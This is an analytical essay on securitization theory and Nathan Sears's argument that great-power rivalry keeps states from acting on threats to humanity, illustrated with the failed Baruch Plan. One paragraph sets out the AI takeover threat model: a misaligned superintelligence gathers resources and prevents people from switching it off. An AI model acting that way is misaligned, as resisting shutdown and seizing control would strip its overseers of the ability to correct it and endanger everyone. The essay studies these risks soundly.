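# AI as a threat to all humanity, and why great-power rivalry defeats that framing

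## What it means to treat something as a threat to humanity

In international relations, securitization is the process by which someone presents an issue as a threat to survival, others accept the claim, and measures that normal politics would not allow become legitimate. Macrosecuritization is the same process when the threat is to a civilization, a world order or humanity as a whole rather than to a state. A warning that artificial intelligence could end or disempower humanity is an attempt at macrosecuritization. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in 2023, argued that such attempts fail when the great powers see the same issue as a contest with each other. He took these terms from a group of researchers known as the Copenhagen School.

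### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Baele and Jalea (2023), in *Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory*, count it as one of two founding texts, along with a chapter Wæver published in 1995. In this theory, calling something a security matter is a speech act, meaning that saying it is itself an action, like making a promise or declaring war. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an online explainer, defines securitization as a process in which a securitizing actor presents an issue as an urgent danger to the survival of something, called the referent object, and a relevant audience must accept this before emergency measures become legitimate.

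The securitizing actor is whoever makes the claim. Anyone can try, but some people are much more likely to succeed. According to Stathopulos (2019), in *The Implications of Securitizing the Environment in Apocalyptic Times*, the 1998 book identifies two advantages: the speaker's social standing, and a danger of a kind that people already associate with threats. A defence minister pointing at tanks on the border has both advantages over a graduate student pointing at a curve on a chart.

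The referent object is whatever the speaker says is in danger and has a right to survive. For most of the twentieth century that meant the state. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde widened the list. They expected to find such claims in five areas, which Romaniuk and Webb (2015) give in *Extraordinary Measures*: military, political, economic, environmental and societal. The societal area covers groups that defend an identity, such as a minority that fears for its language.

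The audience is the people who must accept the claim. Until they do, the claim is only a securitizing move, and most moves fail. An open letter about a danger to humanity is only a move, however many people sign it. The audience is also the vaguest part of the theory. Stathopulos collects the criticisms, including Thierry Balzacq and Holger Stritzel's point that different audiences respond to different kinds of claim, which leaves open whose acceptance counts. For dangers to all humanity, the audience is mainly the governments of the great powers, since they control the relevant weapons, industries and treaties.

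Acceptance permits extraordinary measures such as conscription, secrecy, emergency powers, a moratorium on some technology, or a crash programme to build a weapon. Romaniuk and Webb describe the change as a spectrum. At one end a government ignores an issue, in the middle officials and the public argue about it, and at the far end the government treats it as an emergency to which the usual rules do not apply. Critical Legal Thinking quotes the 1998 book's phrase for this last step, "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

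Wæver has never treated securitization as good in itself. In *Afterword* (2017), a commentary on Arctic politics, Wæver credits it with focusing attention but adds that necessity then overrides debate, and that some people become protectors while others become the protected. Other governments also react, often by escalating. On this view, much of diplomacy consists of working out the other side's red lines to avoid pushing it into declaring an emergency of its own. The possibility of securitization can therefore shape what everyone does.

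Road accidents and terrorism both kill people suddenly on an ordinary day. Andrej Zwitter and Jaap de Wilde put road deaths in 56 states at about 150,000 a year. Terrorist attacks killed an average of 5,312 people a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004, less than 5 per cent of that road toll. Yet governments have responded to terrorism with wars and mass surveillance, while they respond to road deaths with speed limits, vehicle inspections and insurance law. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since terrorists adapt and can escalate while a dangerous junction stays as it is, but the number of deaths does not explain it. Leaders told their publics that terrorism threatened the survival of the nation or its way of life, which hardly anybody has tried to say about traffic, and enough people agreed.

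Securitization theory works better as a vocabulary than as a predictor. Baele and Jalea reviewed 171 papers on securitization from 15 leading journals and classed 89 as primarily theoretical. Of the other 82, only 48 had a method they could identify, and 13 explained it thoroughly. The five journals based in the United States published just 8 per cent of the papers. The theory is now being used to explain what Washington and Beijing do about AI, but it has had little uptake in American scholarship and not much systematic testing anywhere, which is a reason to examine the individual cases closely.

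### Claims on behalf of more than a state

The Copenhagen School expected threats to be constructed mostly at what it called the middle level, among states and other organised political communities. Buzan and Wæver (2009) restate the reasons in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*: such communities easily construct each other as threats, whereas it is hard to find an audience for claims made on behalf of individuals or the whole international system.

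When one government arms against its neighbour, the neighbour usually arms in response, which looks like proof of the original threat. Each government has an office that speaks for the nation and a public that already thinks of itself as "we". A danger to a single person is usually too small to move a parliament to suspend its rules. Humanity has the opposite problem. It includes everyone, so there is no outsider to fear in common, and no government speaks for it.

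By 2009 Buzan and Wæver suspected that they had overlooked a kind of claim that falls between the level of the single state and that of the whole system, and that had organised the security policy of dozens of countries for decades. They named these claims macrosecuritizations. Like other securitizations, they have an actor, a referent object, an audience and measures, but in Stathopulos's summary of the paper, a macrosecuritization also packages many smaller securitizations into one of a higher order. During the Cold War, a strike in Italy, a coup in Central America and a checkpoint in Berlin all became episodes in one struggle, and a local politician could give a local quarrel more weight by tying it to that struggle.

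A claim can bind people across borders only if it rests on something that holds beyond one nation. Buzan and Wæver call such a basis a universalism and distinguish four kinds.

| Kind of universal claim | What its speakers hold | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusive | One way of organising human life is best, and all people could adopt it | Liberalism and communism |
| Exclusive | One group has a right to stand above the rest of humankind | Nazism |
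| Existing order | The institutions that states share, such as sovereignty, are in danger | Defence of the state system against transnational terrorism |
| Physical threat | Something endangers human life on a planetary scale | Nuclear abolition, climate change |

The Cold War was a contest between two inclusive universalisms, in which Washington and Moscow each offered a model of society to everyone on earth and named the other's model as the danger. But inclusive universalisms do not all unite people equally well. In a note to *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver observe that liberal democracies tend to recognise one another as alike, while a communist state tends to see itself as the only true one and other communist states as impostors. Fascist states, whose creed is about their own nation, see each other as simply different.

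The war on terror, which the United States declared after the attacks of September 2001, combined two kinds of claim. Romaniuk and Webb describe it as a defense of Western liberal democracy, or Western civilization more broadly, which is an inclusive claim. Its supporters also made a claim about the existing order when they spoke of protecting the society of states from people who respected no state. Romaniuk and Webb count the war on terror as a success. More than 60 states backed the Proliferation Security Initiative, a scheme to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, more than 30 sent forces to Iraq, and nearly 40 committed forces to Afghanistan. Governments also took part to stay on good terms with Washington, so these figures probably overstate belief in the threat somewhat. Still, few appeals on behalf of humanity have drawn comparable support.

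Nuclear abolition belongs with the physical threats. Its best-known emblem is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves towards or away from midnight. Vuori (2010), in *A Timely Prophet*, reads each resetting of the clock as a securitizing move, or a move to calm things down, with a global referent object. Yet each superpower also meant to protect itself from the other with nuclear weapons. Romaniuk and Webb quote Buzan and Wæver as saying that the securitization of nuclear weapons "was a counterpoint to the securitization of the other side". People who feared the bomb wanted fewer bombs, while those who feared the Soviet Union or the United States wanted enough to deter it. A government could sincerely hold both fears, but it had to decide which took priority when it drew up a budget.

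Climate change is a physical threat too, but speakers have differed over what it threatens. Stathopulos distinguishes three versions of the claim. In the national-security version, a warming world endangers the state. In the human-security version, it endangers people's safety. In a newer version, which Stathopulos links to Greta Thunberg and the protest group Extinction Rebellion, it endangers civilization itself. Speakers who use the newest version attack the older two as too narrow and too slow, rather than incorporating them as the 2009 definition would suggest. This suggests that a claim about all humanity may have to compete with claims about nations instead of absorbing them.

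The cases that organised world politics, such as the Cold War and the war on terror, differ fairly clearly from those that mostly did not, because they involved an identifiable enemy. A warhead or a gas is not an enemy in itself, and people identify one only when they ask whose warhead it is.

### Security constellations

Buzan and Wæver use the term "security constellation" for the way security claims at different levels link to, rank or contradict one another. Wæver describes these claims as interlocking, with existing claims forming the setting for new ones. The concept is broader than the School's older "regional security complex", a group of neighbouring units whose security problems are so entangled that nobody can handle them separately. A constellation can also include global issues, transnational movements and distant actors.

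The referent object, the thing to be defended, can change at each level of a single chain of events. In *Greenland in Arctic Security*, Jacobsen, Wæver and Gad trace how the contest between NATO and the Warsaw Pact affected Thule, in Greenland, where the United States built an air base. At the highest level, each side was defending its bloc. One level down, the base compromised Denmark's full sovereignty over Greenland. Further down, the forced relocation of the Inughuit, who lived there, threatened their identity as a group and the livelihood of hunters' households.

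A warning about one threat can also support both a shared cause and competition. In the Arctic, as Wæver notes, concern about the climate gave Indigenous organisations a stronger voice abroad. It also drove talk of rivalry between states, because melting ice opens sea lanes and uncovers minerals.

Wæver also observes that people who guard different referent objects often cannot recognize each other's claims as security claims. States that speak in terms of sovereignty tend to accept only other states or domestic opponents as threats. Someone who warns of a threat to humanity therefore enters a debate that national claims already dominate, and officials may hear the warning mainly as information about what a rival could do.

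### The claim about AI

The more recent argument that AI threatens humanity is roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that it would act as its makers intend. A system that pursued some other goal would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, since both would help with almost any goal. People would probably lose a struggle against a far more capable system. They could go extinct, or survive but no longer decide what happens to them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists this loss of control alongside more familiar dangers of an arms race, such as automated nuclear decisions and fear of a shifting balance of power, and presents it as the danger policymakers most need to be told about.

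Securitization theory deals only with whether governments accept that claim, not with whether it is true. An audience can accept a false claim, as the American and British governments did in 2003 over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, or ignore a true one. Computer scientists might settle the technical dispute without changing any government's policy. A warning's success or failure is therefore not evidence of whether the danger is real.

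AI policy researchers already use the theory in this way. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, treats talk of existential risk from AI as securitizing moves that draw attention, authority and regulatory resources. The comparison also shows that the theory is good at explaining how AI got onto the security agenda but much worse at explaining what each government then did about it, which depended on that government's institutions.

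### Existential security

Buzan and Wæver studied people who make security claims, whereas Sears (2020) made one in *Existential security*. The article concerns "anthropogenic existential threats", dangers that originate in human action and could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. Sears argued that because security means protecting some referent object from threats to its survival, policymakers should treat these dangers as security matters, with humankind as the referent object.

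There were already two competing security frameworks: national security, which protects the state, and human security, which protects individual people. Sears found serious limits in both and thought the national security framework could make threats to humanity worse. For example, a government concerned only with its own country's safety from a rival has good reason to build more nuclear weapons, which endanger everyone.

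Sears made a second argument, about material conditions, in another paper, and the memorial post *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces that paper's abstract. States protect themselves by war, armed force and the balance of power, and Sears held that these "modes of protection" no longer match the "forces of destruction" that people have created. No country can survive on its own against a danger that would kill everybody, so a doctrine of self-help no longer makes sense.

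Hobson and Corry (2023), in a commentary also called *Existential security*, welcome the framework as the first in its field to bring in an explicit theory of security, but dispute Sears's assumption that the logic of security stays the same whatever the referent object. They argue that this logic took shape from around 1940, as ministries of war gave way to institutions of national security, and that it carries habits of "us and them" from that time. They also object to treating risks as threats. A threat is imminent and leads directly to harm, while a risk may be distant and uncertain, and emergency powers against every possible risk would have no natural limit. This objection has some force for AI, where the feared system does not yet exist and its opponents want action before it does. Separately, they worry that those who speak for humanity may be extending their own power.

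National and existential security need not conflict in principle. Writing about nuclear weapons in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) points out that a state that neglects humanity's survival also undermines the core aim of national security, because its own people would die with the rest. By that reasoning, great powers should be the most receptive to warnings about threats to humanity. In later work, Sears set out to explain why they seldom are, and concluded that their fear of each other tends to outweigh their fear of the danger they share.

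## Sears's theory of why great powers fail to act

Sears developed his explanation in *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, his doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto. He defended it in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023, *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*), shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sears wanted to explain why the great powers have come to agree that a few issues, including the spread of nuclear weapons and biological warfare, threaten humanity's existence and call for extraordinary action, but have not agreed on this for others, including climate change and AI (Belfield, 2023, *Nathan Sears*, a tribute from a colleague at Cambridge).

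Sears argued that the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers reach a consensus or carry their rivalry into the issue. He hoped to turn the dissertation into a book, but he died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, the day after presenting the argument at a conference there.

### What counts as failure

Sears defines macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with "a reasonable claim to speak with legitimacy" on an issue describes it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do not respond strongly enough.

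The speaker must have a reasonable claim to legitimacy. This rules out cranks, whom governments have good reason to ignore, but it leaves open who decides which claims are reasonable. Physicists who had helped to build the atomic bomb plainly qualified when they warned about it. When a technology has not been built yet, experts may disagree about whether it poses any danger, and people on both sides can have a reasonable claim.

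The speaker must also say that humanity is in danger. A general who warns that enemy missiles could destroy the country may be right, but this security claim concerns only one country, so a weak response to it would be a failure of national defence.

The definition also requires a proposal for escaping the threat through extraordinary measures. Someone who says that humanity is doomed whatever it does doesn't meet this requirement, because they have asked for nothing that a government could fail to provide. A request for better labelling or a new technical standard doesn't meet it either, because normal politics can deliver those.

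Sears counts only the response of states, so public support alone does not make an episode a success. Sears also wrote that the warning must "catalyze" the response, meaning that it must help cause it. If a government gives up a weapon because its generals see no use for it, the danger falls, but the warning has not clearly succeeded.

The hardest part of Sears's definition to apply is the standard for the response, which must be "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger and ensure the security of humankind". A treaty that halved the world's nuclear warheads would reduce the danger but probably not ensure humanity's security, since thousands would remain. Sears asked whether the resulting action was enough, as well as whether the audience accepted the claim, so anyone who applies his definition has to judge how large the danger was.

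### Why the decision falls to the great powers

Sears's dissertation abstract, which appears in *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*, starts from the premise that no world body has both the authority and the capabilities to "speak" and "do security" for humanity. The UN secretary-general can speak, but cannot make a great power open a laboratory or close a factory. So the decision falls to the great powers, and they have to make it together. If one restrains itself alone, its rivals still pose the danger, and it may end up weaker than they are.

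Sears thought this gap between technology and politics might be a very general problem. In a separate paper he offered it as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations if intelligent life is likely to exist elsewhere. He suggested that intelligent species may acquire the means to destroy themselves before they build the political structures that would stop them, though nobody can check this against other species. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, he called war and the balance of power outdated, and said much the same of nation-states and the anarchy in which they live. In the dissertation he took those states as given and asked when the strongest of them would cooperate.

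Scholars have usually ranked great powers by armies, wealth or status. In 2021 Sears proposed instead that a state is a great power if its own capabilities pose an existential threat to humanity. He applied this test to eight leading states (China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and to three dangers: nuclear war, climate change and AI. Only China, Russia and the United States qualified. France, India and the United Kingdom also have nuclear weapons, so having them was evidently not enough to qualify.

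The test is attractive because it matches responsibility to power. Everyone needs the agreement of the states that could destroy everyone, and Sears inferred that those states have a greater share of the duty to act. But a single list of states does not fit all three dangers equally well. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals but nothing comparable in AI, and a climate agreement without India would leave out one of the largest emitters. The test also covers only states, although private companies own much of what matters in energy and computing. Belfield credits the 2021 paper with prompting further research on who creates and owns the means of destruction, and in whose interest.

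### Two framings in competition

People within each great power disagree about what the danger is. Some adopt the humanity framing, which Sears called humanity securitization, and others adopt the national framing, which Sears called national securitization. Because the great powers are both the main speakers and the main audience for these claims, much of the argument is among officials of the same government.

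| | Humanity framing | National framing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is in danger | All people | The nation |
| The threat | The technology or process itself, whoever controls it | A rival that gets ahead |
| The remedy | Mutual restraint, joint control, limits on sovereignty | Military strength, deterrence, a lead over the rival |
| The cost of delay | The danger grows and becomes harder to undo | The rival gains ground |

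The remedies suggested by the two framings conflict. Foreign inspectors in a weapons laboratory guarantee that everyone is keeping the agreement under the humanity framing, but are spies under the national framing. A government can try to follow both at once by building a weapon while it negotiates to ban it, but its rival will see the weapon being built and doubt that the negotiations are sincere.

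Delay is harmful under either framing, but people disagree about what is urgent. Those who fear the technology want to restrain it early, before anyone depends on it, and see a two-year pause as a precaution. Those who fear the rival want to build early and think the same pause would help the rival.

The history of the bomb suggests that the first group is right to be in a hurry. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's work, examines how states adopt a dangerous technology and then cannot give it up. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, describes this as an instance of the Collingridge dilemma. When scientists invented nuclear weapons, people disagreed about whether the weapons threatened humanity's existence. By the time most people recognised the danger, societies had organised themselves around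 the bomb in ways that made it hard to remove. If this is the general pattern, supporters of the national framing only have to win the argument while the technology is new.

The humanity framing is also at a disadvantage because it has to prevail in every great power that could undo an agreement. Suppose there are three such powers and each has an even chance of adopting it. If their choices were independent, all three would adopt it only one time in eight. But the choices are not independent, because each government watches the others. One government's restraint could reassure the rest, but a single crash programme could make things worse by giving every other government a reason to start its own.

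In Sears's theory, when the humanity framing prevails, it "can open space" for the great powers to agree, though they may still not do so. When the national framing prevails, rivalry leads them to put national power ahead of human survival. The great powers can therefore fail to act even if everyone believes the warning, because macrosecuritization fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

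### Three conditions that favour one framing or the other

Sears named three things that affect which framing prevails: how stable the international distribution of power is, how powerful domestic actors are and what they want, and what political leaders believe about threats. The dissertation's abstract gives no mechanism for any of them, but one can infer plausible mechanisms from the rest of the theory.

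When the ranking of the great powers is fairly settled, each can forgo a weapon without much fear of losing its place. When the ranking is shifting, a rising power sees a chance to catch up and a leading power worries about staying ahead, so both have reason to treat a new technology as a prize. By this reasoning, 1972 was a better moment for restraint than 1946, because Washington and Moscow had reached rough nuclear parity by 1972, while in 1946 Washington had the bomb and Moscow was still working on it. Technologies powerful enough to endanger humanity are often powerful enough to upset the distribution of power, so they cause some of the instability themselves. Agreement therefore tends to be hardest when a dangerous invention is new, which is also when states would lose least by giving it up.

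Domestic actors matter because leaders learn about threats from them, whether they are scientists, officers, intelligence agencies or companies with a product to sell. A defence ministry promotes the national framing as part of its ordinary work, with a permanent staff, a budget and secret information that outsiders cannot check. Scientists who promote the humanity framing usually have other jobs, and they may lose their access once a government no longer needs them, as many of the atomic scientists did after 1945. Experts can still have a good deal of influence, as they did over the response to the ozone hole, but the national framing typically has more staff and money behind it. Where a technology is profitable, the companies that sell it may also prefer an argument for building more of it.

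Leaders' beliefs can differ even when they face the same weapon. In the 1940s, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, or even for world government. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. Even if Truman had been fully convinced, Stalin's indifference would still have been a large obstacle, because an agreement needed both of them.

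People can also believe in a danger without giving it priority. The same summary cites surveys, from the Cold War and more recently, in which many Americans and Russians thought that nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, but most of them did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and his colleagues suggested in 1986 that this was because people thought of nuclear war as a worry for the distant future and felt that they could do nothing about it. Politicians appear to take much the same view, particularly those with a limited term in office. In Sears's theory, great-power consensus requires leaders to put the common danger above their rivalry, and a leader can believe in the danger for an entire career without doing that.

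Sears's abstract does not rank the three conditions or cover cases where some favour action and others do not. Power might be stable while the leader is sceptical, or a convinced leader might face a hostile defence establishment. The theory is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for predicting the outcome in such mixed cases.

### Ten episodes and three case studies

Sears surveyed ten episodes in which people warned of a threat to all humanity. Four were at least partial successes: nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter, which is the prediction that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and chill the planet. The other six were the international control of atomic energy, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss.

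Four successes in ten episodes is better than the theory's reputation for pessimism might suggest, but it should not be read as a 40 per cent success rate, because the episodes overlap a good deal. Four of them concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. A researcher who combined the climate episodes, or divided the history of arms control more finely, would get a different fraction.

Sears studied three cases closely: the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the making of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, which was a partial success, and AI from 2014 onwards, which was still under way when he wrote. These are sensible choices for tracing how a framing gains or loses support inside governments, but three cases are too few to separate the effects of three conditions that may well change together.

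Belfield asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, given that the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme ever. Researchers could reasonably classify it as a success if they want to explain agreement, since the great powers did agree, or as a failure if they want to explain safety. Sears's own definition requires the response to be enough to reduce the danger, and by that standard a treaty that one superpower secretly violated on such a scale has a much weaker claim to success.

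Belfield also proposes adding the international control of anti-ballistic missiles to the list of agreements, as an excellent example of great-power consensus and cooperation. The addition would lengthen the list but might not help the theory.

### What would count against the theory

Sears's theory would be weakened if great powers that plainly saw an issue as a contest still took joint action large enough to reduce the danger. Limits on anti-ballistic missiles could be such a case. If Washington and Moscow accepted them mainly to protect their own deterrents, then national security thinking led to restraint, contrary to the theory. Non-proliferation raises a similar doubt, since the great powers mostly ask other countries to do without weapons that they keep for themselves, and could do so for entirely selfish reasons.

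Failures to act where there was no rivalry would also count against Sears's theory. Sears counts biodiversity loss as a failure, but it is hard to see which great-power race would explain it. The cost of action, the slowness of the damage and the lack of any single remedy may be enough to explain it. One such case does not refute a claim about the general pattern, but several would suggest that rivalry is only one cause of failure, and probably not the central one.

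If every great power adopted the humanity framing and they still failed to act, that would be weaker evidence against Sears's theory, because Sears claimed only that this framing makes consensus possible. Such a failure would still be informative, especially if it happened more than once.

To run any of these tests, a researcher needs evidence of the framing that is independent of the outcome. Otherwise, the researcher could infer from any signed treaty that the humanity framing had prevailed, and nothing could prove the theory wrong. The best evidence comes from minutes, budgets and private letters written before the decision, where officials had less reason to disguise their motives. Public speeches are weaker evidence, since a leader who wants to win a race may still talk about humanity.

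Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) offer a rival explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, which examines nuclear weapons and climate change. They find that the state-centred structure of international politics inclines policymakers to "eternalize" threats to all humanity, which roughly means treating them as permanent conditions. Warmer relations between the great powers would not help much if that structure were the whole explanation. It cannot be, because the world consisted of sovereign states throughout the period Sears studied, and the results still varied. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 after failing to agree on atomic energy in 1946. The distribution of power, the governments' advisers and their leaders had all changed in the meantime, so Sears was at least looking at the right kind of cause.

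## The attempt to control atomic energy, 1942 to 1946

Sears's first case begins in 1942, when hardly anyone knew there was anything to control. In the middle of that year Franklin Roosevelt approved a full programme to build an atomic bomb, now known as the Manhattan Project. He did so by approving a report from his science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, which described the necessary plants in detail and predicted a bomb by early 1944 but contained almost nothing about the weapon's purpose. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had urged the government to act, feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The German programme never came close, according to the Nuclear Museum, but by the time anyone could be sure of that, the American programme was enormous. The bomb was therefore framed in national terms from the start, and anyone who saw it as a danger to humanity had to argue against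 a project already under way.

### Bohr's appeal to Roosevelt and Churchill

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took that argument to both leaders in 1944. He had escaped from occupied Denmark the previous autumn, and the British told him about the project when he reached England. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) reproduces long passages from the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt in July 1944. In the memorandum, he argued that a permanent menace to human security could outweigh any temporary advantage from the bomb. He proposed that governments agree on control before the bomb was ready, which would require them to share scientific information and open their industry and military preparations to one another. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he asked for international control over every major technical enterprise. He was proposing extraordinary measures on behalf of humanity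 to an audience of only Roosevelt, Churchill and, through them, Stalin.

Bohr argued that the allies could not judge one another's sincerity until they discussed what each would concede. He wanted the side in the lead to make an offer early, while it was still an ally and had no finished bomb, because that would be good evidence of sincerity. The same offer a year or two later might look like "an attempt at coercion".

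Niels Bohr did not expect his campaign for openness to be easy. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, described the campaign in lectures that The New York Review of Books published. Bohr had close friends in Russia. He was certain that the wartime alliance would not survive the peace as things stood, and he understood that openness would be out of character for the Soviet government. He hoped that a friendly approach to a country that had just fought off an invasion might change its policy, which was unlikely to work but risked little.

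When Bohr met Churchill in the spring of 1944, Churchill bickered with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr hardly got to speak. Bohr (1944) then warned Churchill in a letter, *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, about the competition that the weapon could set off. Oppenheimer knew of no reply. Roosevelt was friendlier, and in August he gave Bohr a long interview that left him greatly encouraged.

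Three or four weeks later the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and turned Bohr down. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for the project, they rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to bring it under international control, and agreed that they might use it against Japan. They also ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood Bohr, who wanted a private approach to Stalin first and a public announcement only if that went well.

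Even a sympathetic adviser misunderstood Bohr. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, recorded a few days later his understanding that Bohr wanted to disclose the bomb at once, use it to threaten Germany, and let Britain and America control it and keep the peace after the war. Over a few conversations, the proposal in Bohr's memorandum to protect everybody had become nearly the opposite, a proposal for two countries to dominate the rest.

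Bush worried that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, but he could not say so to Roosevelt with Cherwell in the room. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he recorded telling Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that the president seemed to have only partly thought the matter through. The decision was kept so secret that after Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated copy. Stimson had to ask London for one, and it arrived with a covering note from Churchill, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

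### The scientists in 1945

Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise him and the new president, Harry Truman, on the future of atomic energy. Its scientific panel, which included Oppenheimer, recommended that the United States talk to its allies about that future before it firmly decided to use the bomb. On 21 June the committee agreed that Truman should raise the subject with Stalin at the Potsdam conference the next month. At Potsdam, Truman sent his interpreter away to keep the conversation casual, walked over to Stalin, and mentioned a powerful new weapon that might be used on Japan. Oppenheimer remarked that this was "carrying casualness rather far". By Truman's account, Stalin wished him luck.

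Several scientists at the project's laboratory in Chicago had written the Franck Report that June, named after the physicist James Franck. Like Bohr, they placed their hope in international control, and they had to persuade officials in the War Department. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, bypassed those officials and appealed directly to Truman, with the signatures of 68 members of the laboratory, to try to prevent the bomb's use against Japan. Szilard strongly feared an arms race, but because he was writing to a president, he opened the petition with the welfare of the United States and its earlier fear of an atomic attack.

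The scientists also disagreed about timing. According to a draft letter to accompany the petition, some thought that postponing any demonstration of the bomb might improve the chances of a reciprocal agreement with Russia, while others thought that delay would breed distrust. The disagreement made no difference, since according to the Nuclear Museum neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

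After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and many formed the Federation of American Scientists to press for international control. For a while the shock of the bomb helped them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Zaidi and Dafoe, who describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when influential people seriously considered proposals that would normally have sounded naive.

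### From the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to the vote

The American plan grew out of a question from two senators. In late 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada had agreed to seek international control, and James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, was about to take the idea to Moscow. Senators Vandenberg and Connally asked what the word "safeguards" meant. Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to work out an answer, and Acheson appointed a panel under David Lilienthal that included Oppenheimer.

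The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 attributed the danger to rivalry between nations over the materials for bombs. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority, rather than national governments, control every technology needed to make a bomb, while countries remained free to benefit from nuclear power. This would have made inspection much simpler, because any reactor or enrichment plant in national hands would have been a violation, and inspectors would not have had to judge what it was for. For the plan to take effect, first Truman and then Stalin had to accept it.

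Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He told its twelve members that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead", in a speech that Lewis-Jones uses as an epigraph. Few officials have said so plainly that everyone was under threat. But Baruch had added punishment for violators to the plan, and he insisted that no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape it. The United States would keep its bombs until adequate controls were in place.

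Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He too claimed to speak for people everywhere. He proposed a convention that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons. It would also require the destruction of all existing ones within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), which is written from a strongly Soviet point of view. Only the United States had atomic weapons, so the proposal depended on Washington's agreement to give them up.

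The two sides argued through the summer. *Atomic Energy*, a press report from New York, says Gromyko told a closed committee on 31 July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that cooperation among nations was the only real guarantee. He wanted the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, to deal with violations. The Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946) reports his objection that no country had the right to tell others to accept its plan or have no convention at all. The French delegate, Alexandre Parodi, complained that the commission had so far found only obstacles and persuaded it to ask its technical committee whether effective control was possible.

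Baruch forced a decision at the end of the year. Gromyko (1946), in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, informed Moscow that Baruch had submitted his text on 5 December and that the commission was due to report to the Security Council on the 31st. According to a contemporary news story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the new authority would report serious violations to the UN, and a grave one might give other countries the right to defend themselves, which would let them bypass the veto by going to war. The Soviet Union abstained in the final vote on the ground that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to a US Energy Department history, OSTI's *International Control*. Winning the vote achieved nothing, because the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where Moscow could block them. The plan had failed by early 1947, though delegates went on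 debating it into 1948.

### How well Sears's three conditions fit

The distribution of power is the explanation that fits best. The United States had a monopoly that the Soviet Union was trying to break with a crash programme. Under Baruch's terms, Moscow would have stopped that work and let in inspectors while the United States still had bombs. If the agreement had then collapsed, the United States would have had bombs and the experience of building them, and the Soviet Union would have had neither. Washington was also afraid, because American conventional forces were going home while Soviet troops were still in the middle of Europe, and the bomb made up for the difference. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues which concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American nuclear dominance, which is the appearance of coercion that Bohr had predicted.

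Sears's condition about domestic actors is harder to apply. Soldiers and officials did shut scientists out at important moments. Bohr lost his access to Roosevelt and never got to see Stimson, and Bush assured the president that a group of "somewhat disgruntled" physicists had stopped talking to outsiders. But three senior officials, Stimson, Bush and Conant, thought international control was necessary, and in early 1946 scientists helped write the American plan. Scientists had more influence over the content of the American proposal than over its timing, which by Bohr's reasoning mattered more. This evidence also covers only the American side. An account of who advised Stalin, and what they wanted, would be a much better test of the condition.

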